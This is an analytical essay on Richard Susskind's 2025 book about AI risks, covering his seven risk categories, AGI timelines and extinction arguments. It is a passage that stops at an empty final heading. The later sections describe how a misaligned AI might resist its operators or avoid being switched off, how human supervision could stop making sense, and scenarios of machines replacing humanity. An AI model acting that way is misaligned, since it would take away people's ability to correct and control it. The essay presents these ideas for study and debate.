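# Richard Susskind on the existential and catastrophic risks of AI

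## From the 1980s to 2025: how Susskind came to worry about AI

Richard Susskind (born 1961) is a British writer and adviser on law and technology who became known for predicting that computers would take over much of the work of lawyers and other professionals. In March 2025 Oxford University Press published his *How to Think About AI: A Guide for the Perplexed*, in which he turned from the professions to humanity as a whole. He sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence into seven categories, the first of which is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He thinks the worst outcomes are improbable but that it is foolish to dismiss them.

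Susskind trained as a lawyer and was hopeful about AI for most of his career. His later worry grew out of ideas he had already used to argue for optimism.

### Expert systems and a mistake about chess

Susskind began working on AI as a student in Glasgow in 1981, according to Paul Morrison's review *How to Think About AI* (2025), and by the middle of the decade was at Oxford, where he took a doctorate at Balliol College with a thesis on how AI could be applied to law. AI in law then meant expert systems. Susskind's *Expert Systems in Law* (1987) examined these interactive programs, which legal specialists helped develop and which guided ordinary practitioners through problems outside their knowledge.

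In 1988 Susskind and Phillip Capper, who then chaired Oxford's law school, began selling the Latent Damage System, a program that dealt with a single statute, the Latent Damage Act 1986. It came on two floppy disks with a hardback book. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a talk by Richard and his economist son Daniel, describes how the program was made. Capper explained how he reasoned about the Act, and the developers turned his explanation into a program. A user who knew nothing of the subject could then find out whether the Act applied and when it became too late to sue.

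People had written every rule in such a program and could, in principle, read and change them all. Hardly anyone building one worried about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off advanced AI systems. In a 1985 interview recalled in The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025), Donald Michie, a wartime code-breaker who became a pioneer of British AI, told the reviewer that the point of the field was to put machines "more under the control of human beings, not less".

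In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a paper based on a report he submitted to the Council of Europe in January 1990, Susskind named six practical difficulties. Too few people knew both law and computing, experts would not spare the time, there was no settled method, the software tools were poor, testing was hard, and nobody knew who would be liable for bad advice. Except for liability, and perhaps testing, these are obstacles to building the systems rather than dangers the systems would pose once built. He expected AI to begin delivering substantial business benefits in the 1990s.

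Progress on legal expert systems stalled soon after the Latent Damage System appeared, during one of the slumps that researchers call AI winters. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a later retrospective by a researcher who, like Susskind, started out in the 1980s, treats the whole line of work as a failure that still has some appeal.

Susskind drew a different lesson from the period, based on chess. In the 1980s he and his colleagues believed that no computer would beat the world champion. They reasoned, plausibly, that grandmasters cannot put their skill into words and eventually appeal to intuition, and that a skill nobody can explain cannot be programmed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player considers perhaps 100 in a turn, and it did not need Kasparov to explain his skill because it played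 by a different method. The Susskinds later called this error the AI Fallacy, the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Much of the 2025 book builds on correcting this mistake.

### The optimistic books

In *The Future of Law* (1996), Susskind forecast that lawyers and clients would come to communicate mainly by email. In a London lecture with his son, *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* (Susskind and Susskind, 2017), he said the Law Society of England and Wales had responded that he should not be allowed to speak in public. The Susskinds use the story to make listeners less sceptical of the next forecast. The account is his own, and one correct forecast does not make the others reliable (the 1990 paper is a fair counterexample), but the story helps to explain why he has so little patience with professionals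 who declare a technology irrelevant to them.

He was nevertheless an insider. He served as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice for 25 years from 1998, under six successive heads of the judiciary, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' notice *Richard Susskind steps down as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice*. While in the post he wrote *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) and *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), and co-wrote *The Future of the Professions* (2015) with Daniel.

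The last of these has the boldest thesis. Father and son describe two futures, one in which professionals use technology to do their old work more efficiently and another in which increasingly capable systems do the work instead. They expect the second to win in the long run, when "our professions will steadily be dismantled" (quoted in 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, 2016). They meant this as good news, because most people cannot afford a first-rate lawyer or doctor, and machines could give them the expertise without the fee. Their talk ends with the book's closing thought, that we now have the means to share expertise far more widely and "should also have the will".

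The Susskinds also give warnings in the talk. They ask whether a machine should ever pass a life sentence or decide to turn off a life-support system, and they fear that large technology companies will replace the professions as gatekeepers of knowledge. They use the word "existential" too, but for a challenge facing "traditional professionals".

### What kind of book he wrote in 2025

Susskind's *How to Think About AI* (2025) runs to 202 pages, or about 170 without the notes and index, and is written for readers with no technical background. Its twelve chapters fall into five parts, on understanding AI, thinking differently about it, making it work, confronting the risks and contemplating the future. Part Four, on the risks, has two chapters and takes up roughly forty pages. Susskind sorts the dangers in one chapter and asks what to do about them in the other. He offers ways of framing the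 question rather than a technical case that advanced AI will turn on its makers, and he addresses people who would otherwise leave the question to the industry. He tells ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?* that technology is too important to be left only to the technologists.

The most important of these frames is a contrast between process-thinkers, who want to know how a system works, and outcome-thinkers, who want to know what it brings about. Susskind's example of a process-thinker is the linguist Noam Chomsky, and his example of an outcome-thinker is Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State. LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* (2025) and Publishers Weekly's *How to Think About AI* both report the pairing this way. The Critic reverses the two men, and Polly Botsford, in Legal Cheek's *Book review*, confuses the contrast by describing process-thinkers as people who ask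 what a thing does.

LLRX oversimplifies Kissinger's view when it sums up the disagreement as one between Kissinger, who admires AI, and Chomsky, who finds it nearly worthless. According to The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, Kissinger began to worry about the future of humanity after hearing a talk about a program that played Go, and in 2018 he wrote that AI meant the end of the Enlightenment. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2023) describe generative AI as a philosophical and practical challenge on a scale not seen since the Enlightenment began. An outcome-thinker, then, has no particular reason to be cheerful, because the results that impress him may also frighten him.

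### Why "it does not really think" is no comfort

People often answer worries about AI by saying that a chatbot only predicts the next word and does not really think. Michael Cross, in the Law Gazette's *How to Think About AI*, calls this sort of half-knowledge a crutch because it lets lawyers conclude that AI will take somebody else's job. Susskind calls that conclusion "not-us thinking".

The remark fails as reassurance about larger dangers for the same reason. It describes how a system works, whereas harm depends on what the system does once someone has connected it to the world. Morrison quotes Susskind making this point: "What these systems do is of paramount concern, rather than how they do it." Deep Blue beat Kasparov without understanding chess as he did. In their talk, the Susskinds describe a program that forecasts US Supreme Court decisions about as accurately as leading scholars,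 though it knows nothing about law in any human sense. If expert performance does not require human-like thought, the absence of such thought does not limit what a machine can achieve, for good or ill.

The argument removes only one source of comfort. Someone who accepts every step may still think catastrophe very unlikely, because the systems are less capable than they look or because people will keep them in check. The contrast also tends to hide a reason for people worried about loss of control to care about process. Whether a machine that behaves well in tests will keep doing so in new conditions depends partly on what is happening inside it. Susskind half concedes this in a passage Morrison quotes, where he makes the good complaint, typical of a process-thinker, that "we already don't fully understand how our most advanced AI systems work".

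In a Czech review, *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, Kristýna Mlčáková (2025) notes that Susskind's preference between the two camps shows throughout, though she finds that he gives readers enough of the competing views to choose for themselves.

Susskind is also impatient with what he calls technological myopia, the habit of judging a technology's long-term potential by the faults of its current version. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, discusses this alongside what he calls irrational rejectionism, the dismissal of systems by critics who have never tried them. Myopia is the more serious problem when it comes to AI's risks, because a government that looks only at today's chatbots will write rules only for them.

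### Five guesses about where AI is going

To get readers past the current version, Susskind lays out five hypotheses about the future of AI, in rough order of ambition:

1. Hype: the excitement is largely a fad, and AI will fall well short of what its promoters claim.
2. Generative AI plus (he writes "GenAI+"): none of the reviews quotes his definition, but the name and its place in the order suggest that today's text and image generators keep improving without becoming generally intelligent.
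3. AGI, or artificial general intelligence: in Susskind's rough definition, a computer with the full range of human intellectual capabilities.
4. Superintelligence: AI greatly exceeds human intellectual performance in all fields.
5. Singularity: humans and AI merge, in The Critic's gloss, though other writers use the word for the point at which self-improving machines outrun human understanding.

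Reviewers disagree on how many hypotheses there are. Mlčáková says there are six but names only five. The sixth may be the AI evolution hypothesis, which The Critic's reviewer includes. It holds that humanity's cosmic role may be to create the intelligence that replaces it. Of the other five, Susskind focuses mostly on AGI, and he wants governments and businesses to plan for its arrival between 2030 and 2035.

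Loss of control matters more further down the list. If the hype hypothesis is right, it barely arises. A system with the full range of human abilities might be able to resist correction, and a superintelligence might be very good at it. Frances Gibb (2025) reports in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age* that Susskind believes computers remain within our control for now.

### "Sometimes even scared"

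Susskind acknowledges that he has changed his mind. Botsford reports that he begins the chapter on categories of risk by calling himself "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" by the problems that AI might cause. Morrison quotes him as having become "more sharply aware of the range and scale of the threats", and paraphrases him as admitting that he once rather overlooked them. Botsford remembers that Susskind could make even the end of lawyers sound like a positive, and asks where "Reassuring Richard" has gone.

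It is harder to say why he became worried. In the passages that reviewers quote, he does not name an argument or incident that changed his mind. ABA Journal, after interviewing him, attributes the change to the speed and direction of recent advances, which fits what he says elsewhere. On his website, he writes that breakthroughs in AI used to come every five to ten years and now come every six to twelve months. Gibb quotes him calling ChatGPT the most remarkable breakthrough in his 40 years in the field. Yet the jacket of his book presents ChatGPT as only the latest chapter, with systems not yet invented likely to matter far more in the 2030s. He seems more alarmed by the course and pace of progress than by any single product.

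Susskind's picture of the technology has changed surprisingly little. In 2017 he and Daniel were already telling audiences that processing power was growing exponentially and that machines were taking on more and more human tasks. They suggested that by 2050 an average desktop computer might have the processing power of all humanity combined. They drew conclusions from this about doctors, lawyers and accountants. In 2025 his premises are similar: AI is ever more capable, it is accelerating, and there is no finish line. But he now applies them to everybody. Readers who found the earlier forecasts overexcited will therefore object to the new fears for the same reasons, and those who accepted the forecasts need to explain why the consequences would stop at the professions, if that is what they believe.

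Susskind is still hopeful about AI. He describes the defining challenge of the age as "saving humanity with and from AI". He opens one chapter by saying he is afraid, but the last risk he lists there is the harm of failing to use AI at all.

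## The seven categories of risk in the 2025 book

Susskind titles the chapter that opens with his fear "Categories of Risk". It takes up about eighteen pages, judging by the contents list on obalkyknih.cz, a Czech site for book covers and contents pages. Mlčáková reports that he begins with three attitudes to the dangers of AI (one far too positive, one negative and one undecided) and then names seven kinds of risk. Morrison's review, *How to Think About AI*, lists the same seven in the same order.

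The definitions of the categories are less certain than their names. Jerry Lawson's LLRX review has a table that describes each category in one line. He credits the table to Susskind, but the wording may be Lawson's own, since Mlčáková describes some of the categories differently.

| Category | Lawson in LLRX | Mlčáková |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | Threats to humanity's long-term survival or potential | The end of humanity or the collapse of social structures |
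| Catastrophe | Large disasters or social disruption short of extinction | Anything people would call catastrophic, such as loss of life, injury or damage |
| Political | Effects on democracy, governance, surveillance and autonomy | Dangers to do with power, democracy and freedom |
| Socio-economic | Effects on jobs, inequality, social cohesion and bias | Problems that AI speeds up, such as unemployment and the gap between rich and poor |
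| Unreliability | Errors, inaccuracies and "hallucinations" | Chiefly bias |
| Reliance | Over-dependence or misplaced trust | Growing dependence on AI |
| Inaction | Failing to develop or deploy beneficial AI | Leaving AI and its potential unused |

The two reviewers disagree about social collapse. It would be a catastrophe under Lawson's wording and an existential risk under Mlčáková's. They also disagree about bias, but both may be right. A recruitment program that marks women down makes a mistake about each woman who applies, and over thousands of applicants it widens a social inequality.

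Extinction is first on the list but takes up little of the chapter. Mlčáková cites about two pages for existential and catastrophic risk together, three each for political and socio-economic risk, and four for unreliability and reliance.

### Where catastrophe ends and existential risk begins

In *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, an account of an interview with Susskind, Marr (2025) distinguishes the two gravest categories of risk by whether they involve extinction, much as Lawson does.

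Susskind's endnotes to the chapter, also on obalkyknih.cz, supply examples of a catastrophic risk and an existential one. He cites a *Financial Times* article on AI's potential for bioterrorism. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, about as many as the 1918 influenza pandemic, that would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. He also cites the mathematician John von Neumann on self-replicating machines, and Eric Drexler's "gray goo" hypothesis, in which tiny robots that copy themselves consume the planet. Susskind calls the hypothesis controversial, and it is an extreme case, but it would be existential because nobody would be left to recover.

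Whether humanity could recover is a better test of existential risk than the number of deaths, because the usual definition also covers the loss of humanity's long-term potential. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might kill relatively few people and still destroy that potential. The test also partly settles the reviewers' disagreement about social collapse, which is existential if permanent and otherwise catastrophic.

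People living through a collapse may be unable to tell which kind it is. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how a series of smaller disruptions might become irreversible. Each one slightly weakens democratic institutions, markets or social trust, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. No single disruption need look existential, so somebody who puts each one in a less serious category could miss their combined effect.

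A catastrophe harms the people it directly affects and those who depend on them, while extinction kills everyone alive and also prevents all later generations from existing. For this reason, many philosophers consider extinction far worse than a disaster that kills nine people in ten.

Gibb reports that Susskind thinks the weaponisation of AI and accidental destruction are both possible but unlikely. Either could end in catastrophe or extinction, depending on how far the damage went.

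### Power and work

Susskind divides political risks into those involving power, democracy and freedom. The Publishers Weekly review of *How to Think About AI* quotes his phrase "relentless surveillance". In the endnotes he relies heavily on his younger son Jamie, a barrister and the author of *Future Politics* and *The Digital Republic*, and refers readers to the latter for the idea of "unaccountable power". The people at risk are those whom a government or company can watch and influence but who cannot vote it out, appeal against its decisions about them or even find out what those decisions are.

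Susskind is most specific about companies. He tells Marr that data, chips and computing capability are "in the hands of a very small number of non-state-based organizations". He calls this a fundamental risk, then asks how society should redistribute the wealth that AI creates when "the old wealth creators are no longer needed". The two concerns are connected because owners of factories and offices have always needed workers, which gave workers an income and some leverage. If machines do the work, their owners keep the income, and workers lose both their wages and their leverage. Concentrated control of AI therefore belongs under both political and socio-economic risk.

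Unemployment is Susskind's main socio-economic example. If machines can do everything people do, he asks Marr, "how will people earn a living?" He also asks what they will do with their lives. This is a separate problem, because a state could pay everyone an income and still leave them with nothing they felt was worth doing. In this part of the chapter, he cites reading that covers both questions: John Maynard Keynes's essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", his elder son Daniel's *A World Without Work*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which is about finding meaning in a world that has solved its practical problems.

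The question he puts to Marr assumes machines that can perform every human task, which is roughly the AGI hypothesis. But large job losses could come well before that. Gibb reports his view that driverless vehicles will have "colossal consequences" for a tenth of the labour force, and a vehicle can replace a lorry driver without general intelligence. People can also end up worse off without losing their jobs. Mlčáková mentions his concern about inequality between those who have access to AI and those who do not.

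### Systems that fail and people who depend on them

Unreliability covers a system's mistakes, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot produces as fluently as true ones. These mistakes usually harm someone other than the person using the AI, such as a client whose lawyer cites a case that never existed.

Susskind thinks people judge these errors too harshly. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Goodreads page for *How to Think About AI*, he writes that we accept human error but are "nervous about extending the same tolerance to our machines". The reader replies that nobody would use a calculator that was sometimes wrong without warning. Susskind has a point where a machine makes fewer mistakes than the professional it replaces. But the reader's point is that the error rate isn't all that matters, because an error that people can anticipate and catch does less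 damage than a rarer one that looks exactly like a right answer.

Reliance on AI is a danger even when the system makes no errors. Susskind's endnotes cite E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" straight after the works on jobs and abundance, about where one would expect reliance to be discussed. In the story, people live underground and a vast machine meets all their needs. Nobody remembers how to repair it, and when it breaks down they die. Gibb quotes Forster's line that "Man was dying, strangled in the garments he had woven". Engineers can make a system more reliable, but this may well increase reliance on it, because people who never have to step in lose the skill to do so.

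Lawson's definition also mentions inappropriate trust, which raises the question of when trust is appropriate. Another reader of *How to Think About AI* reports on Goodreads that Susskind's answer is that we do not ask microwaves, watches or judges to explain themselves, because we are confident that they were developed and tested responsibly. The reader objects that an engineer could explain a microwave completely, given time, and that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI. The objection is stronger for microwaves than for judges, because judges' brains are opaque too. But we know judges' limits from centuries of experience, and judges give reasons that a higher court can overturn.

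### The harm of not using AI

Susskind uses "inaction" to mean missing economic opportunities, neglecting solutions to social problems and failing to avert disasters, rather than failing to regulate AI. "Risk aversion brings its own risks," he adds in the passage, which a reader quotes on the Goodreads page for *How to Think About AI*.

The risk of not using AI is easiest to see in medicine. Susskind tells Marr that he opened a talk to 2,000 neurosurgeons by saying that patients do not want neurosurgeons. They want health, and surgery is today's best answer to certain problems. He imagines tiny monitors that would detect illness before symptoms appeared, sparing many patients the operation. If such a system worked and a regulator held it back for five years, some people would fall ill or die in the meantime. They would be as badly off as the victims of a faulty system, but harder to identify,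 since no one would know which patients a warning would have saved.

The other six categories each give a government some reason to slow AI down, and if they were the whole list, a ban would seem to remove every risk without harming anyone. Because inaction is also a risk, a ban would harm people too, and a minister has to weigh that harm against the harm it would prevent. Inaction can even have consequences as grave as those at the top of the list, if AI could have helped to stop a pandemic or some other global disaster.

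However, the category gives no method for making the comparison. Lawson's definition refers to "beneficial" AI, and people often disagree about whether a system is beneficial. The two kinds of mistake are also unequal. A government that is too cautious about a medical system can approve it later, though too late for the patients who have died, whereas nobody can correct a decision that leads to extinction. So the risk of inaction is a strong argument against delaying a well-tested diagnostic tool, but a much weaker one for hurrying to build superintelligence.

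### One blackout under several headings

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance supply and demand across a region. The system was trained on data from mild winters and misjudges a severe cold spell. The engineers in the control room no longer check its decisions because it has been right for three years. The grid fails for a week, hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, and several thousand people die.

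This is a catastrophe caused by both unreliability and reliance. If the company restored power to wealthy districts first, it also caused socio-economic harm. If it had turned down a better system that would have predicted the cold, someone could reasonably blame inaction too.

The blackout falls under so many headings because Susskind sorts risks in more than one way. He names existential, catastrophic, political and socio-economic risks after the harm that people suffer, unreliability and reliance after the cause of the harm, and inaction after a failure to act. The overlap hardly matters in a checklist, since it is better to notice a danger twice than to miss it, but it matters more for measurement. Mlčáková reports that Susskind wants people to assess risks by their likelihood, severity and time frame. Anyone who did this for each category and added up the results would count the blackout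 at least three times.

The mixture also scatters three dangers that specialists usually keep together:

- Accidents are often failures of reliability, but their results go under catastrophe or, at the extreme, existential risk.
- Misuse has no heading among the causes, so it appears only through its effects. A terrorist's pathogen is a catastrophic risk and a police state's cameras are a political one.
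- Loss of control is existential if it is permanent and ends humanity's say over its own future, and perhaps only catastrophic if people regain control in time. Where people hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back, it begins as reliance.

Unreliability is an especially poor category for loss of control. A system that resisted its operators might be highly reliable, in the sense that it competently pursued the wrong goal, and making it more accurate would not correct the goal.

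Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors sorted the dangers of AI by cause in 2023. AI Safety Book's *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* summarises their four categories: malicious use, where people deliberately do harm with AI; an AI race, where competition pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them; organisational risks, where human factors and complex systems make accidents more likely; and rogue AIs, which are hard to control because they may outperform people at many tasks. The blackout would fall mainly under organisational risks, a category more useful to the electricity company than "catastrophe" because it directs attention to the control room.

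The most important difference is that this classification brings out the race and Susskind's headings do not. Treating inaction as a risk becomes awkward in a race, because a developer that fears falling behind can cite the benefits of AI as a reason to skip safety tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with catastrophe, however, and their four causes leave no obvious place for a patient whom an unused AI system would have saved. Susskind's list makes it easier to see who gets hurt, which is probably what a general reader or a minister wants to know first.

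CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses a newer scheme that divides risks into misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and systemic risk. Systemic risk arises when AI becomes entangled with economic, political or logistical systems and responsibility is spread over so many actors that no single cause stands out. Society may end up in a state nobody chose, even if each AI system does what its makers intended and each user behaves responsibly. Mass unemployment could happen this way, with every employer making a sensible decision to automate. Susskind's socio-economic category covers the resulting loss of income, but it does not show that there may be no faulty machine to repair and no wrongdoer to stop. CeSIA accepts that some risks will still fall between its three categories.

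## How seriously the book takes extinction and loss of control

Susskind gives extinction little space in his chapter on risk, but he argues for taking it seriously throughout the book. Reviews and interviews between them show an argument with five steps:

1. AI is becoming more capable at great speed, with no end point in sight.
2. Governments and businesses should therefore plan for AGI to arrive between 2030 and 2035.
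3. Such powerful systems could cause a catastrophe or even extinction, because somebody uses them as weapons or because something goes wrong by accident. Neither is likely.
4. A threat that large demands action even if it is unlikely.
5. It is therefore wrong to wave the subject away. Gibb quotes Susskind's verdict that doing so is "either disingenuous or plain daft".

Susskind's verdict is aimed at people who refuse to discuss the question. He can't mean that everyone who expects humanity to survive is a fool, because he himself thinks the worst outcomes improbable. But he doesn't allow for someone who has studied the arguments, thinks the risk is tiny and would rather spend the money on malaria. That person is neither dishonest nor foolish, and deserves to be told how small a risk must be before it is reasonable to ignore it.

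### The computing-power calculation

To support his claim about speed, Susskind tells Marr that the computing power available to train AI systems doubles every six months. That makes 20 doublings in a decade, which he calls "a 1-billion-fold increase". But 20 doublings produce only about a million-fold increase (2^20 is 1,048,576). A billion-fold increase takes 30 doublings, or 15 years at his rate.

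Computing power may not grow a million-fold in a decade. Susskind writes in an endnote that the doubling time may be lengthening from six months to ten, though nobody yet has a decade of evidence for this. Doubling every ten months would mean 12 doublings in a decade, or about 4,000-fold growth.

The argument still holds after the correction, because it needs only rapid growth, not a particular multiple. A million times as much computing power does not make a system a million times as clever. On one common picture, each doubling improves performance by a roughly similar amount, so the number of doublings matters more than the total multiple. Susskind had the number of doublings right, given his six-month doubling time. If the doubling time is really ten months, he should expect noticeably slower progress, which would be a bigger problem for his timetable than the arithmetic mistake. Either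 way, the calculation does not show how many doublings it takes to get from today's systems to AGI.

His other evidence is that breakthroughs are coming faster, though he says in the Marr interview that the recent ones are "not necessarily technological breakthroughs" and include new ideas and new uses. If he used a stricter standard for the breakthroughs of the 1950s to the 1970s, some of the acceleration is due to that difference in standards.

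The claim that there is no end point in sight is harder to test. LLRX quotes Susskind's view that most predictions are "irredeemably flawed because they ignore the not yet invented technologies". He is criticizing people who predict the 2030s from today's chatbots. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own forecasts, which an unforeseen obstacle would upset as much as an unforeseen invention would.

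### Why 2030 to 2035

Susskind seems to take his dates from expert opinion rather than the computing figures. According to Thomson Reuters, he notes in the book that experts who once expected AGI in 20 to 40 years now expect it in five to ten. Counting from publication in 2025, that gives 2030 to 2035.

Such a large change of mind among specialists is evidence that something important has happened. It is also a reason to be careful with their predicted dates, because people who have recently revised a forecast by decades may have to revise it again. Many of them also work for companies that are trying to build AGI. In his review, *How to Think About AI*, Morrison quotes Susskind's warning that technology leaders are often "too vested" to speak objectively about AI's effects. Susskind nevertheless relies on the opinion of the wider AI community when he answers people who find AGI fanciful.

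Susskind is not consistent about how confident he is that AGI will come. According to Morrison, he calls AGI "a probable future" in the book and says that failing to face it would be unforgivable. In a 2026 podcast from the legal services company Axiom, also titled *How to Think About AI*, he says he is taking no formal position and is not predicting that AGI will certainly come. He rejects the view that progress will soon stall. He finds it "wildly more plausible" that today's methods will become fully reliable and then go no further, though he doesn't adopt that view either.

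Planning for AGI does not require much confidence about when it will arrive. A town builds flood defences without predicting a flood in a given year, and a government could prepare for AGI arriving by 2035 even if it thought the chance was one in five. Susskind tells Axiom that it is "a dereliction of duty" for leaders not even to plan for AGI, because its effects would be so profound, "both positive and negative".

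A government could plan for AGI without planning for extinction, because it could accept that AGI will arrive in 2032 and still think the chance of its killing everyone is negligible. Most of what Susskind discusses with Axiom concerns machines that work as intended and leave lawyers with less to do.

### From improbable to urgent

Susskind appears never to say how unlikely he thinks a disaster is, but a figure from the mathematician Timothy Gowers makes Susskind's reasoning easier to examine. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers writes that if mathematicians working on AI safety cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers is not discussing Susskind, so applying the figure to Susskind's argument is a reconstruction.

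The calculation multiplies one in a thousand by the world's population of a little over eight billion. "Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of a thousand the mathematicians' work makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. The answer is the same whether they reduce the risk from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. Susskind needs this result because it explains how a person can think extinction improbable and still have a strong reason to act.

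One objection is that these probabilities are guesses, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25%. In the same answer, which Gresham College's *Human-led AI* quotes, he said he was not sure that it was easy to put a number on it and that his own would "fluctuate all the time". If the numbers are that uncertain, multiplying one of them by eight billion gives a figure that looks like a measurement but is still a guess.

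Gowers accepts the uncertainty and treats it as a reason to investigate. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried he should be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a stronger reply, because he starts from the risk that people should be willing to tolerate. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (2025), he gives a range for that risk that goes down to one in a billion and concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He too has to estimate the actual risk, but even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the systems would still be at least a thousand times too dangerous by his standard.

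Russell's reply works against people who say the risk is uncertain, but not against those who think it really is below one in a billion or that the whole story is science fiction. Susskind can't win over these doubters by pointing to the size of the disaster, since anybody can invent a disaster that large. If a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless he gets ten pounds, nobody should pay him, however enormous the loss he describes. Susskind seems to see the problem, because Gibb reports that he asks doubters not to shrug off a threat that is "credible if improbable". The size of a threat counts only if the threat is credible, and that requires a believable account of how the disaster would happen. Such an account is fairly easy to give for a weapon, since a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen without the machine having any new kind of motive, but it is harder to give for accidental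 destruction by an AI system.

Gowers's sum also leaves out the losses that reducing the risk might cause. The world loses little if a few mathematicians change subject, so even a small reduction in risk justifies the effort. But if a ban on training larger models cut the risk by the same 0.1 points and delayed medical advances that would have saved ten million people, it would do more harm than good, counting only people now alive. Susskind cannot ignore such losses, because he includes inaction among his seven categories of risk. His argument therefore supports research, planning and safety testing much more strongly than a long halt, which would have to reduce the risk by considerably more to be justified.

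Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the developers of generally intelligent systems must eventually deal with existential risk, but denies that the problem is as pressing as alarmists think. Its reason is that AI companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, though it acknowledges that the industry disagrees. Susskind's urgency therefore depends on his timetable, though whether 2026 bears that timetable out is a separate question. If AGI were a century away, he could agree with Brookings and leave the problem to people who knew more. If it may be five or ten years away, work on treaties and safety methods that take that long to develop has to begin now.

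### Half out of the bottle

Susskind says that the genie is only half out of the bottle, meaning that people still control their computers. According to The Critic, he says it will stay half out for only about another decade. But in the passage that LLRX quotes, he guesses that people have "at least a decade" to decide what future they want and bring it about, though he adds that the future will depend largely on how they react in the next few years.

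That guess fits awkwardly with his dates for AGI. A decade from the book's publication ends in 2035, so if AGI arrived in 2030, half of the time for deciding would come after machines had matched the full range of human abilities. Susskind must either think that people could stay in charge of such machines for some years or be less sure of his early date than he sounds.

According to Mlčáková, Susskind considers four long-term possibilities. AI could take over completely. People could merge with it. People and AI could remain physically separate in a "joint enterprise" dominated by AI. Or people could shut AI down, which he does not think is feasible. Mlčáková does not give his reason, but the New Statesman (2023) makes the usual argument that commercial competition and geopolitical rivalry rule out even a pause.

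Susskind thinks violent destruction unlikely, but at least two of the three futures he considers feasible involve some loss of human control. Under coexistence, the machines would dominate. People might live well, as pets often do, but they could not be confident of correcting the machines or switching them off.

In the Axiom podcast, Susskind describes one way people could lose control of AI, though he is talking about legal work. Once systems come close to AGI, he says, "the whole idea of human supervision begins not to make sense". He means that a lawyer would have nothing useful to add to a machine's answer. A supervisor who could no longer judge the machine's work would also be unable to tell whether it was pursuing the wrong aim.

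Researchers who worry about misaligned goals, meaning goals other than those the developers intended, concentrate on this possibility. They argue that developers reward a system for behaviour they like but do not write its goals, so a system that behaves well in training may have acquired a goal that only happens to produce the right behaviour there. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a sufficiently capable system might resist its operators without any hostility. The Spectator quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, on the first step of this argument: "You don't get what you train for." They add that a machine might do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which would leave its operators little time to react.

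Susskind's thirty favourite books on AI include Russell's *Human Compatible* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which both make the argument at length, but no reviewer describes him working through it. His endnotes on existential risk cite a warning from Stephen Hawking and about five seconds of a lecture by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the chapter on remedies, he refers readers elsewhere for a full discussion of alignment, then cites Aristotle on justice and the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who denied that moral values are objective. He seems more interested in whose values a machine should have than in whether engineers can reliably give it any.

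This is the weakest part of Susskind's case. He largely leaves it to other writers to explain how a machine might come to act against its makers, and that explanation is what would make accidental destruction credible. Readers already persuaded by the technical argument will not miss it, but calling sceptics daft does little to help those who ask why a computer would ever want to harm anybody.

### The AI evolution hypothesis

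The most startling idea in the book is the AI evolution hypothesis, which Susskind credits to cosmologists such as Martin Rees. He tells Marr that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and humanity only a couple of hundred thousand years old, so our one lasting contribution may be the machines that "pervade the universe and replace us".

Several eminent scientists have said similar things. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, writes that people disagree about how fast we are moving towards machines that surpass us, but not about the direction. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that the environmental scientist James Lovelock argued in his last years that our time as the "prime understanders of the cosmos" was nearly over. The New Statesman quotes Hinton as saying that humanity may be "just a passing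 phase in the evolution of intelligence".

Reviewers disagree about whether Susskind believes the hypothesis that leads to an AI takeover. The Critic's reviewer says he is unhappy with the five other hypotheses about AI's future and focuses on this one. Morrison says he does not conclude that such far-reaching scenarios are likely.

Morrison is closer to the truth. Susskind believes part of the hypothesis, since Mlčáková reports his view that AI will surpass humans and that we are on the threshold of a new era. He treats replacement as a possibility. He told Marr "it may well be", which goes further than a neutral report but is not a prediction. He does not want replacement to happen. According to Mlčáková, he sets out a choice between defending the primacy of humans and defending that of AI, and ends the book with a call to support AI while protecting future human beings and what is wonderful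 on Earth. Gibb quotes him urging people to "shout loudly" for humanity's future.

The hypothesis also leaves open how and when the replacement would happen. If our descendants gradually merged with machines over a million years, many people would see that as a continuation of human history. If machines killed everyone in 2040, the cosmos might still end up full of intelligence, but that would not make up for the deaths. Governments have to prevent the second outcome, even if a cosmologist can treat both as steps in the same evolution.

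### What he wants done

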